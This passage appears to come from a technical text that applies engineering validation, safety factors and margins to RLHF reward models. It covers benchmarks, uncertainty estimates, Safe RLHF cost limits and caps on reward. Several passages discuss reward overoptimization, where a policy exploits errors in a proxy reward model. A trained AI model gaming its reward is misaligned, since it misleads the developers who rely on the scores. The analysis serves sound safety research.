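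Adding a discrepancy function δ does not by itself recover the right parameter. Setting θ = 1 and δ = 0.1L² fits the measurements perfectly, but so does setting θ = 1.15 and δ = 0.1L² − 0.15L. Any value of θ can be offset by some δ, so even unlimited data determine only the sum of the model's output and δ. This hardly matters within the tested range of loads, because the sum predicts the bending. Outside that range, a Gaussian process for δ returns toward its prior mean, usually zero, and the prediction then depends on the value of θ. To determine θ, engineers need other information, such as a separate measurement of the material's stiffness or a physical reason why δ must be flat near zero load.

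Preference data have a similar ambiguity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models raters who differ in how reliably they choose the better response. The model multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores by a factor for the rater. This factor is near zero for someone who picks at random and negative for someone who tends to pick the worse response. The choices depend only on the product, so doubling every rater's factor and halving every score difference leaves the data just as likely. Liu and colleagues separate the two by assuming they know part of the rater factor in advance.

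With that assumption they derive confidence intervals for the scores. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, which amounts to setting δ to zero. The intervals therefore cover the uncertainty from having too few comparisons, but not the error from a quality that the features miss. A bias common to all raters is even harder to detect. If everyone who labels the data favors confident-sounding answers, we cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether people value confidence or the raters mistook it for accuracy.

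### Cross-validation and the optimum

A surrogate also has to agree with its simulator. Engineers often check this by *cross-validation*, which doesn't require them to reserve simulator runs for testing. They split the runs into groups, fit the surrogate to all groups but one, measure its errors on the omitted group, and repeat this for each group. They usually summarize the errors as an average squared error. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each group is a single run.

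This average can be small while the error at the optimum is large. The region around the optimum fills very little of the design space. With ten design variables, a box spanning a fifth of each variable's range fills about one ten-millionth of the total volume. A few hundred runs spread over the whole space will almost certainly miss it, so the average will include no errors from that region. The optimizer's curse also tends to make the error at the chosen design larger than a typical one. In the treatment example, the straight line fit closely on average but failed where the search ended.

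Mehmani (2015), in *Uncertainty-Integrated Surrogate Modeling for Complex System Optimization*, says cross-validation is often inadequate for judging a final surrogate and proposes a way to estimate its error within a chosen region. His method fits surrogates to increasingly large subsets of the runs, records each one's median and maximum errors on the remaining runs, and extrapolates the trend to estimate the error of a surrogate fitted to all the runs. On benchmark functions, these estimates were up to a hundred times more accurate than those from leave-one-out cross-validation. The method assumes that errors shrink smoothly as runs are added, and it needs some runs in the region of interest.

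### Bayesian-validated surrogates

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what a fixed number of random test runs can guarantee when nothing is known about the simulator's smoothness. Yesilyurt and Patera (1993), in *Surrogates for Numerical Simulations; Optimization of Eddy-Promoter Heat Exchangers*, run the simulator at N random designs that played no part in fitting the surrogate, and record the largest error, E. Consider the share ε₁ of the design space where the surrogate is worst. A random design misses this share with probability 1 − ε₁, and all N designs miss it with probability (1 − ε₁)ᴺ. If at least one design hits it, the error everywhere else is no larger than E. The surrogate's error is therefore at most E on all but a share ε₁ of the design space, with confidence 1 − ε₂, if

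N = ln ε₂ / ln(1 − ε₁).

With both ε₁ and ε₂ at 0.1, this takes 22 runs. Another 22 runs would either raise the confidence from 90 to 99 percent or reduce the unchecked share from 10 percent to about 5. The formula holds for any surrogate and any number of design variables, but with many variables, a small share of the volume can span most of each variable's range. In ten dimensions, a box containing a tenth of the volume can span 79 percent of each range.

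The optimizer may end up inside the unchecked share ε₁, so Yesilyurt and Patera consider a set of designs instead of a single one. The set contains the designs with the best predictions and is twice as large as the unchecked share. The difference between the best and worst predictions in the set is s. At most half of the set can lie in the unchecked share, so at least half of its designs perform within E + s of the predicted optimum. Yesilyurt and Patera call E + s the *predictability gap*.

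The engineers applied the method to a heat exchanger in which a row of cylinders stirs the fluid in a channel. They searched for the cylinder position and radius that minimized an objective combining pumping power, material and any shortfall in heat transfer. Each simulation cost about $75 and took six hours on 16 processors. They used 22 runs to fit the surrogate and another 22 to validate it. In one study the predicted minimum was 0.190, with E = 0.061 and s = 0.022, for a gap of 0.083. A new simulation of the proposed design gave 0.194, much closer to the prediction than the guarantee required.

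The gap bounds how far actual performance may differ from the prediction, but not how much worse the chosen design may be than the best possible one, which the surrogate may have missed entirely. Yesilyurt and Patera can also locate the true optimum if they assume that the objective function has a single local minimum, but in this study the region guaranteed to contain it was essentially the whole design space.

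The same formula works for a reward model if we check random responses from the reference policy instead of random designs. Checking 22 responses would show, with 90 percent confidence, that the score is off by at most E on all but a tenth of responses. But by the same arithmetic, the highest-scoring of 22 responses comes from the top-scoring tenth 90 percent of the time. If that tenth is where the reward model is wrong, the check gives almost no protection. Reducing the share of responses outside the error bound to a thousandth would take about 2,300 checks. Each check would need the response's true value on the same scale as the scores, which a rater who only picks the better of two responses doesn't provide.

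### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

The usual test of a reward model is its *pairwise accuracy*, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Because this is an average over pairs, it has the same weakness as a surrogate's average error.

A reward model could rank every response correctly except that it puts the worst one percent at the top. It would order 98 percent of pairs correctly, because it would misorder only those with exactly one response from that worst one percent. Best-of-100 would nevertheless pick one of the worst responses 63 percent of the time. The proxy with normally distributed noise in the shrinkage example orders only 75 percent of pairs correctly, yet choosing by its score gives better results as n increases.

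Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from Razin and colleagues (2025) that training depends on both a reward model's accuracy and how widely its scores vary across a policy's responses to a prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from.

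### Benchmarks and results after optimization

A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of prompts, so developers can compare reward models trained on different data. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The sixth domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, to check that the model does not strongly prefer one right answer to another. The best model that Malik and colleagues list scored 84.1 percent overall but only 66.3 percent on following precise instructions.

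These benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores gave better best-of-n results in code and mathematics. However, picking the best of 16 responses produces a KL divergence of only 1.8, so the correlation is evidence about light selection.

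The results for reinforcement learning were different. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models and averaged the policy's performance over nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a policy trained directly on preferences. The starting policy had averaged 54.1. These results come from the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so they don't distinguish a reward model that failed soon after that checkpoint from one that never failed.

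Whether the reward model matched the policy's training setup mattered more than its score. The policy performed much worse when the reward model came from a different base model, or when its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. With these mismatches, even some of the highest-scoring reward models gave the policy little or no improvement. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a different base model and a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own setup instead of using the finished model.

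*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) similarly reports that, among top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after reinforcement learning. A benchmark that separates bad reward models from decent ones can still fail to rank the decent ones, which are usually the ones developers have to choose between. In NASA's terms, a high score does not establish that a reward model is valid for its intended use, which includes the policy, the prompts and the strength of the optimization.

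### Calibrated probabilities and uncertainty estimates

For a reward model, *calibration* has a second meaning. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response a 70 percent chance of being preferred, people choose that response about 70 percent of the time. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin of similar predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. A low error doesn't show that a model is useful, because a model that gives 50 percent for every pair has an error of zero when each pair is counted in both orders, but it can't predict which response people will choose.

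Uncertainty estimates add a range to each prediction. *RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods that give each response a score r and an uncertainty u. These define an interval r ± βu, where β sets the width. The smallest and largest plausible differences between two responses' scores bound the probability that people prefer one to the other. For example, scores of 1 and 0 give a 73 percent probability that people prefer the first response. If each score may be off by 0.5, the difference lies between 0 and 2, and the probability between 50 and 88 percent. Ideally, the range is narrow and close to 50 percent for a pair on which people divide evenly, and wide for a pair unlike the training data.

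| Method | Where the uncertainty estimate comes from | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | Disagreement among 20 networks on top of one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | Disagreement among 8 versions of the language model, each with a small set of retrained weights | 4 billion |
| Dropout | Variation in the score when parts of the model's output are switched off at random, 20 times | 4 billion |
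| Bayesian linear head | A formula that gives high uncertainty to features that varied little in the training comparisons | 32 billion |

Preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two members of an ensemble can agree on every preference while one scores everything 5 points higher. That 5-point gap would then look like uncertainty. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training each member to keep its scores centered on zero.

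They trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on the original RewardBench. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10. A similar measure for the ranges, based on how far observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds, was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. It doesn't penalize wide ranges, so bounds of 0 and 100 percent would score perfectly.

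Yang and colleagues therefore also rank the methods by a score that rewards justified confidence. They call a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. With T right and F wrong predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the ranking score is

C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T).

If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident on 40 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, its score is 40/84 − 4/36, or about 0.37.

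The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. Models already trained on 26 million preference pairs gave better results than general-purpose ones, especially for the two methods that leave the language model frozen. Gains shrank as model size increased, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

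All of these figures come from fixed comparisons. Yang and colleagues left out reinforcement learning to judge the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training. The results therefore don't show whether uncertainty rises on the responses an optimizer finds, as it must if developers are to use it as a penalty. The Bayesian linear head, for example, measures novelty only in the language model's features, so a bad response whose features resemble those of familiar good ones gets a high score and low uncertainty.

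*Conformal prediction* sets the width of a prediction interval from observed errors. In its basic form, a developer measures the errors on held-out examples and picks a width that covers, for example, 90 percent of them. New examples from the same distribution will fall inside their intervals about 90 percent of the time, regardless of the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a version that gives each response its own width. On three preference datasets, this version identified reliable predictions better than the alternatives tested. The basic guarantee no longer holds once optimization changes the distribution of responses, and the paper's main experiments did not include such a change.

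### A procedure for reward models

A developer who wanted to follow the engineers' order of work could proceed as follows.

1. **State the intended use.** Write down the policy, the prompts, the optimization method and the largest n or KL divergence planned.
2. **Verify the software.** Check that a response gets the same score alone and in a batch, that the prompt format matches the one used in training, and that the code reports KL divergence per response or per token as intended. There is no counterpart to refining a mesh, because a reward model has no exact equations to solve.
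3. **Measure accuracy and calibration for that use.** Have people compare responses that the policy itself wrote to the intended prompts, and report each kind of task separately. A public benchmark can rule out poor candidates beforehand.
4. **Check the highest-scoring responses.** Draw a large pool for each prompt and have people compare the top-scoring responses with those somewhat lower down. If people prefer the lower ones, stronger selection will do harm. *No agreed method* exists for choosing the size of the pool or the number of comparisons.
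5. **Estimate the discrepancy between the raters' choices and what people want.** Experts with more time, or tasks with checkable answers, can reveal part of it. *No agreed method* exists for the rest.
6. **State the domain of validity.** For best-of-n, this can be the largest n at which step 4 found no decline. For reinforcement learning there is *no agreed method*, because nobody has a measure of distance from the reference policy that reliably predicts where a reward model will fail.
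7. **Repeat the checks after a change.** A new base model, a new set of prompts or a longer training run is a new use.

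## Safety factors and margins

Even a well-checked simulator has some error, and conditions in service can be worse than planned. Engineers therefore make a structure stronger than their calculations require. The *safety factor* is the ratio of the load they design the structure to survive to the highest load they expect in service. The *safety margin* is the difference between those two loads.

### Sizing a bar

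A steel bar must carry a pull of 100 kilonewtons, and the steel starts to stretch permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals, or 250 newtons per square millimeter. Stress is load divided by cross-sectional area, so the bar needs an area of at least 100,000/250 = 400 mm². With a safety factor of 1.5, the engineer sizes the bar for 150 kilonewtons, which requires an area of 600 mm². The safety margin is 50 kilonewtons.

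Suppose the pull acts slightly off-center, which the formula ignores, so that the calculated stress is 20 percent below the true stress. In the 400 mm² bar, the true stress is 250/0.8, or about 312 megapascals, and the bar yields. In the 600 mm² bar, the calculated stress is 167 megapascals and the true stress is 208, so the bar holds. But its real safety factor is 250/208 = 1.2, and it will yield at 120 kilonewtons instead of 150, so the model's error has used up more than half of the reserve.

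People have probably always built with extra strength, but Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, dates the use of numerical safety factors to the second half of the 19th century. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an 1858 textbook by William Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railroad engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. One structure can have several factors, such as one against permanent deformation and another against fatigue. Engineers use additive margins where a ratio would make little sense, as with the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

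### The aircraft factor of 1.5

U.S. rules for transport aircraft require designers to multiply the *limit load*, roughly the highest load expected in service, by 1.5 unless another rule applies. The structure must survive the resulting *ultimate load*. According to *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, no single calculation produced this factor. In the early 1920s the factor was nominally 2.0, and designers used different load factors for different types of airplane. The U.S. Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then engineers had noticed that airplanes whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

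Zipay and colleagues reject the belief, held by many engineers, that the factor of 1.5 came from the aluminum alloy 24ST, which breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it yields. They note that the factor was already in place for tail loads when the Air Corps began using that alloy, and that other common materials had different ratios.

Spacecraft usually have a safety factor of 1.4. It originated in a study for the booster of the X-20, a planned military spaceplane, and came with a separate factor of 1.1 against yielding. NASA programs later kept the 1.4 and accepted 1.0 for yielding. The lower factor was meant to save weight, but the saving is modest. In a formula fitted to aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, structural weight is proportional to the factor raised to the power 0.604, so going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 percent. NASA engineers compensated for the smaller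 reserve by controlling the loads more tightly, for example by updating the ascent software on launch day.

### Partial factors

A single factor treats all uncertainties alike, although engineers know the weight of a concrete floor much better than the weight of the crowd that will one day stand on it. Structural codes for buildings and bridges therefore use *partial factors*, with a separate number for each kind of load and for the material. The engineer starts from *characteristic values*, which are already cautious. For strength this is typically a value that 95 percent of samples exceed. A member passes if

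R_k/γ_M ≥ γ_G G_k + γ_Q Q_k,

where R_k is its characteristic strength, G_k the permanent load, Q_k the variable load, and each γ a partial factor. Common values in the European codes are 1.35 for permanent loads, 1.5 for variable loads and 1.0 for the yielding of steel.

If 60 of the bar's 100 kilonewtons are permanent load and 40 are variable load, the design load is 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 40 = 141 kilonewtons, and the bar needs a cross-section of 564 mm². If 20 are permanent and 80 are variable, it needs 588 mm². Code committees tune the factors so that typical structures reach a target level of reliability.

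Refining partial factors may draw attention away from bigger dangers. Raising a factor from 1.35 to 1.40, for example, does little for a bridge whose designer left out a load. When the European codes were being introduced, Thorburn and MacArthur argued that overemphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk of failure, because the greatest threat to the public is gross error in design or construction.

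### What the factor covers

Engineers disagree about whether the safety factor is meant to cover errors in the model. Zipay and colleagues say it covers loads above the limit load, the extra deflections those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They say it does not cover errors in the structural analysis, poor design, statistical variation in material strength, or manufacturing defects. Engineers account for material variation separately by using conservative strength values, then apply the factor on top of those. Zipay and colleagues also argue that the factor is older than finite-element software, so nobody can have reserved part of it for that software's errors.

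Hansson, a philosopher of technology, gives a broader list from standard accounts of structural mechanics. Safety factors compensate for higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theories of how a part fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The last three are mistakes in the theory or its application, and Hansson doubts that engineers can correct a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. In its view, probabilistic analysis is a complement, useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures.

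Even for loads and strengths, which do have probability distributions, the probabilities of extreme values are hard to estimate. Hansson notes that test data often cannot distinguish between two standard distributions, the gamma and the lognormal. Suppose a load averages 100 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 20. The chance of a load above 120 kilonewtons is about 16 percent under the gamma and 15 percent under the lognormal. The chance of a load above 200 is 1 in 29,000 under the gamma and 1 in 6,300 under the lognormal. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues instead that the probability of failure should replace the safety factor, because load and strength both vary and no single ratio between them has engineering significance.

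Hansson is right about what a factor can do, because the extra 200 mm² of steel in the bar will carry load whatever the reason for needing it. But the same reserve has to cover both modeling errors and storms, so a modeling error leaves less of it for storms. Zipay and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple calculation that assumes normally distributed loads and a structure that fails exactly at the ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations out, a factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, which a load exceeds about 3 times in a million. A factor of 1.4 raises this to 13 in a million. The 20 percent stress error from the bar example reduces the factor from 1.5 to 1.2, which raises it to 160 in a million.

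An engineer who relies on the safety factor to absorb modeling errors leaves less strength for large overloads, which do happen. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji in a gust that imposed loads considerably beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 survived a dive in which the people on board felt up to 5 g.

According to Zipay and colleagues, managers early in the Space Shuttle program accepted a safety factor of 2.0 in place of new tests for modifications to payloads that had already passed tests to ultimate load. The payload community then came to use 2.0 as a general rule for untested structures. A later NASA design standard stated that no "analysis-only" factor removes the need for structural testing, since doubling the calculated strength does not help if the engineer has misunderstood which parts carry the load.

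Their warning matters more under optimization, because the search favors designs whose performance the model overestimates. An error as large as the 26 percent in Yeh's power modules would reduce a safety factor from 1.5 to 1.2 or less.

### How safe a factor of 1.5 is

Acar, Kale and Haftka used a simple model of a representative aircraft part to estimate what each safety measure contributes (*Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*). With a safety factor of 1.5 alone, the estimated probability of failure is between 10⁻² and 10⁻³. Adding conservative material values and certification tests may reduce it to about 10⁻⁷. The actual rate of structural failure in transport aircraft is about 10⁻⁸ per flight segment (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006, *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes*). Acar and colleagues suggest that cautious load specifications and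 redundant structure may account for the difference.

*Including the Effects of Future Tests in Aircraft Structural Design* (Acar, Haftka and colleagues, 2009) uses a later version of the model that shows more clearly why the factor is so weak on its own. It separates *errors*, which affect every aircraft of a type, from *variability* between individual aircraft. The calculated load may be off by up to 10 percent, the predicted strength by up to 10 percent at each of two stages, the thickness by 3 percent and the width by 1 percent. If all of these errors reached their bounds in the unsafe direction, a factor of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.07, and service loads and material strengths vary by another 8 to 10 percent between aircraft. The errors are unlikely to all reach their bounds together, but even half that combined error would leave little margin.

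This model's conservative material value is the *B-basis*, a strength that 90 percent of the material exceeds, with 95 percent confidence. With 50 test samples and a standard deviation of 8 percent, the B-basis is about 13 percent below the average strength. Dividing the safety factor of 1.5 by 0.87 shows that the average strength is about 1.7 times the design load.

*Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (Acar, Kale and Haftka, 2007) found that reducing errors improved safety more than certification testing did, and that testing improved it more than an extra load factor. Tests helped most when errors were large. The ranking is based on assumed error distributions, but it agrees with the practice that Zipay and colleagues recommend, which is to get the analysis right first and reserve the safety factor for the loads. The failure probability also became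 more uncertain as safety measures reduced it, so the 10⁻⁷ estimate is much rougher than the 10⁻² estimate.

### Margins for surrogate models

An ordinary surrogate underestimates about as often as it overestimates, so if it predicts the stress in a part, about half of its predictions are too low, which is the unsafe direction. *Conservative Predictions Using Surrogate Modeling*, by Picheny, Kim and colleagues, compares several ways of pushing predictions to the safe side, including adding a constant to them and multiplying them by a constant.

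On a two-variable test function with 17 training points, adding a constant to the surrogate's predictions worked much better than multiplying them by a factor. For the same share of safe predictions, multiplication caused a much larger average error because it added more where the predicted value was high, but the surrogate's errors were not larger there. A factor would work better if the errors grew in proportion to the prediction. In a second test, on a car part called a torque arm, Picheny and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the stress because its errors were better behaved. Adding a constant to the logarithm is equivalent to multiplying the stress by a factor.

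Making 95 percent of predictions safe roughly doubled a polynomial surrogate's typical error on the test function and raised it by about 80 percent for the torque arm. With 34 training points and a surrogate that passes through each of them, a constant margin left the largest unsafe error almost unchanged, even when most predictions were safe. A small constant covers the many small errors near the training points but hardly affects the few large ones far from them. Margins that grow with the surrogate's estimated uncertainty reduced the largest errors more.

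In *Using cross-validation for reducing risk of non-conservative surrogates in design optimization*, Viana, Picheny and Haftka (2009) use cross-validation to choose the constant from the surrogate's errors on runs left out of the fit. With 20 runs and a target of 90 percent, for example, 18 predictions must be safe, so the margin equals the third-largest underestimate. This needs no simulator runs beyond those used to fit the surrogate. The method gave suitable margins for ten kinds of surrogate on two algebraic problems, and in *Conservative Prediction via Safety Margin* (2009) they applied it to the design of a cryogenic tank.

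However, the target share is an average over the design space, and a search does not choose designs at random. Suppose a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 10 megapascals, and adding a margin of 12.8 to its predictions makes 90 percent of them at least as high as the true stress. The stress limit is 250 megapascals, and a search for light designs finds 20 whose true stress is 255. Each one passes only if the surrogate underestimates its stress by at least 17.8 megapascals, which has a less than 4 percent chance of happening. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 53 percent. An engineer who wants 90 percent confidence in the chosen design needs a larger margin or a new simulator run to check it.

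Even so, the margin moves the answer toward feasibility. Ouyang, Lu and colleagues (2017) used surrogates to plan the cleanup of polluted groundwater and found that surrogate errors could produce plans that violated the constraints. A conservative strategy brought the chosen plan back within them.

### Applying a margin to a reward

In all these cases the margin applies to a constraint, such as a maximum stress, while the optimizer minimizes something else, usually weight or cost. A reward model's score is normally the objective itself, and a uniform margin on an objective has no effect, because subtracting the same number from every score, or dividing every score by the same positive number, leaves the scores in the same order.

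The table shows three responses to one prompt. A reward model scores their helpfulness, and a second model scores their harm. The harm score must not exceed 1.0.

| Response | Helpfulness | Helpfulness − 1 | Helpfulness ÷ 1.5 | Harm | Harm + 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Response A has the highest score in all three helpfulness columns. If its 6.0 is an error and its true helpfulness is 1.0, neither the subtraction nor the division prevents A from being chosen. Adding 0.3 to the harm scores changes the outcome, because A then exceeds the limit and B becomes the best permitted response.

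In engineering too, applying the same safety factor to every design's predicted stress doesn't change how the designs rank. In the drone wing search by Xu and colleagues, a factor of 1.5 would have raised the winner's predicted stress from 224 to 336 megapascals, and the search would have chosen the same wing. The higher figure would have been a more cautious forecast, useful for deciding whether to build the wing at all but not for choosing between wings.

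Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves almost the same way. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Subtracting a constant m from every score multiplies all of these terms by e^(−m/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so the policy doesn't change. Dividing the scores by 1.5 has the same effect as raising β by half. If A and B are the only options, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1, then A's probability is 82 percent with the original scores and 73 percent with the divided ones. The factor weakens the optimization but doesn't account for whether A's score is less reliable than B's. Subtracting a constant does change the policy if developers apply it per token, because a long response then loses more than a short one.

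Reward scores, unlike loads, also lack a natural zero, because preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The same response could score 6 or −2, depending on an arbitrary offset. Dividing −2 by a safety factor of 1.5 raises it to about −1.3, so a correction meant to be cautious makes the response look better.

### Cost limits in training

A safety margin needs a limit to apply to, and developers can create one by turning part of the objective into a constraint. *Safe RLHF*, a method from 2023, trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate *cost model* on judgments of harm. The policy then maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty while keeping the average cost at or below a limit τ, as formulated in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

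The training software enforces the limit τ with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight λ that is never negative. The policy maximizes r − λ(c − τ), where r is the reward and c is the cost. While the average cost is above τ, the software raises λ, which penalizes harmful responses more heavily. While the average cost is below τ, the software lowers λ toward zero. For any fixed λ, the term λτ is a constant that cancels when responses are compared, so τ affects training only by determining when λ rises and falls. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes each requirement as a reward minus its threshold, so a developer can add a margin by changing the number subtracted.

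For the responses in the table, a limit of 1.0 on average harm has no effect, and the policy always gives response A. A margin of 0.3 lowers the limit to 0.7. Ignoring the KL penalty, λ then settles at 5, where A and B score the same after the harm penalty (6.0 − 5 × 0.8 = 2.0 and 4.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 2.0). The best policy gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, for an average harm of 0.7. The policy therefore still gives A most of the time, even though A's harm score of 0.8 is above the limit.

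A limit on average cost differs seriously from a stress limit, which every part must satisfy. If 99 responses have a cost of 0.5 and one has a cost of 50, the average is 0.995, and the policy meets a limit of 1.0. Later methods try to tighten the condition. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs.

Other methods change how training enforces the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. This simplifies training, but the developer must choose a penalty large enough to outweigh the reward gained by exceeding the limit.

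None of these methods removes errors from the cost model. One experiment in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward model and a cost model trained on the same preference dataset. If that dataset lacks some kind of harmful response, the cost model may score such responses as harmless, and optimization will then favor those that the reward model scores as helpful. A margin on the cost limit protects against underestimates of harm up to roughly the size of the margin, as with a stress limit. Cross-validation could in principle set the margin, but it would require known true costs for responses like those the policy writes after training.

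### Upper limits on the reward

A developer can also stop the policy from raising a score once the score stops being informative. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the score at which true performance peaks the *proxy point*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the human reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other text-quality measures as the true objective.

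When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either reward alone, the true objective rose until the reward reached a certain score, called its proxy point, and then fell. The rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other, and the best combination of scores differed from the two proxy points found separately. They located this combination by fitting a surface to the results of several runs, and also developed a search that adjusts the targets within a single run.

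Moskovitz and colleagues then tried several constrained objectives. In one, the policy stays as close as possible to the reference policy while each reward exactly equals its proxy point. If a score rises too high, its multiplier can become negative, which rewards the policy for lowering that score. Another version only requires each reward to be at least its proxy point. This is simpler to optimize, but one score can rise past its proxy point while the policy improves another. They report that their approach improved evaluation performance. It requires measuring the true objective often enough to find the proxy points, which is easy with automatic text measures but expensive when people do the evaluation.

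*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later tested this kind of constraint with a 7-billion-parameter policy, proxies of up to 2.7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. A policy's responses can change while its average score stays the same. For example, it can average 3 by scoring 3 on every prompt, or by scoring 6 on half of them with an exploit and 0 on the rest. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to set a threshold for overoptimization. Their runs were also unstable, as is common with Lagrange multipliers.

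The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounding and reshaping the reward among current remedies. The simplest bound is a cap. With a cap of 4 on helpfulness, responses A and B in the table tie, and a KL penalty then favors the one that the reference policy was more likely to write. Unlike a uniform margin, a cap lowers only the scores above it, so it can change which response wins. This helps if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, but it also removes real differences in quality among those responses.

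### Safety reserves in machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) proposed applying safety factors to machine learning under the name *safety reserves*, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives a formula for them. Let θ be the unknown difference between the training data and the conditions of use, R(h, θ) the expected loss of a model h under θ, and R*(θ) the lowest loss achievable if θ were known in advance. The developer picks the h that minimizes the largest value, over all plausible θ, of either the ratio R(h, θ)/R*(θ) or the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ).

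The ratio of a model's error rate to the lowest achievable rate corresponds to a safety factor, and the difference between the two rates corresponds to a margin. These measures can rank models differently. Suppose the lowest achievable error rate is 1 percent under familiar conditions and 10 percent under unfamiliar ones. One model has error rates of 1 and 15 percent, and another has 3 and 11. The first model is better by largest ratio, 1.5 against 3, but the second is better by largest difference, 2 percentage points against 5. If each error does the same harm, the second is probably the better choice, because its error rate is 4 points lower under unfamiliar conditions and only 2 points higher under familiar ones.

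These reserves can change which model is chosen because each candidate has its own worst case. In that respect, they are closer to worst-case optimization than to the extra steel in a bar. Varshney and Alemzadeh's other example is a constraint that caps the expected harm to members of a protected group at, for instance, 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses "safety margin" differently, for the gap between a model's performance in training and in the open world, which is a shortfall to reduce rather than a reserve.

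Varshney and Alemzadeh also discuss models that pass uncertain cases to a person instead of answering. Such models usually treat a case as uncertain when it lies close to the boundary between two answers. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that this works only where there are many training examples, because elsewhere the position of the boundary is little more than a guess.

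## Designing to a target probability of failure

Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failing, because some loads and strengths vary more than others. *Reliability-based design optimization* therefore puts a limit on the probability of failure itself. The engineer looks for the cheapest design d that satisfies

P(g(d, X) ≤ 0) ≤ p,

where X stands for everything uncertain, such as loads and material strengths, and p is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The function g is positive when the structure works and negative when it fails. The points where g = 0 form the *limit state*.

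### The reliability index

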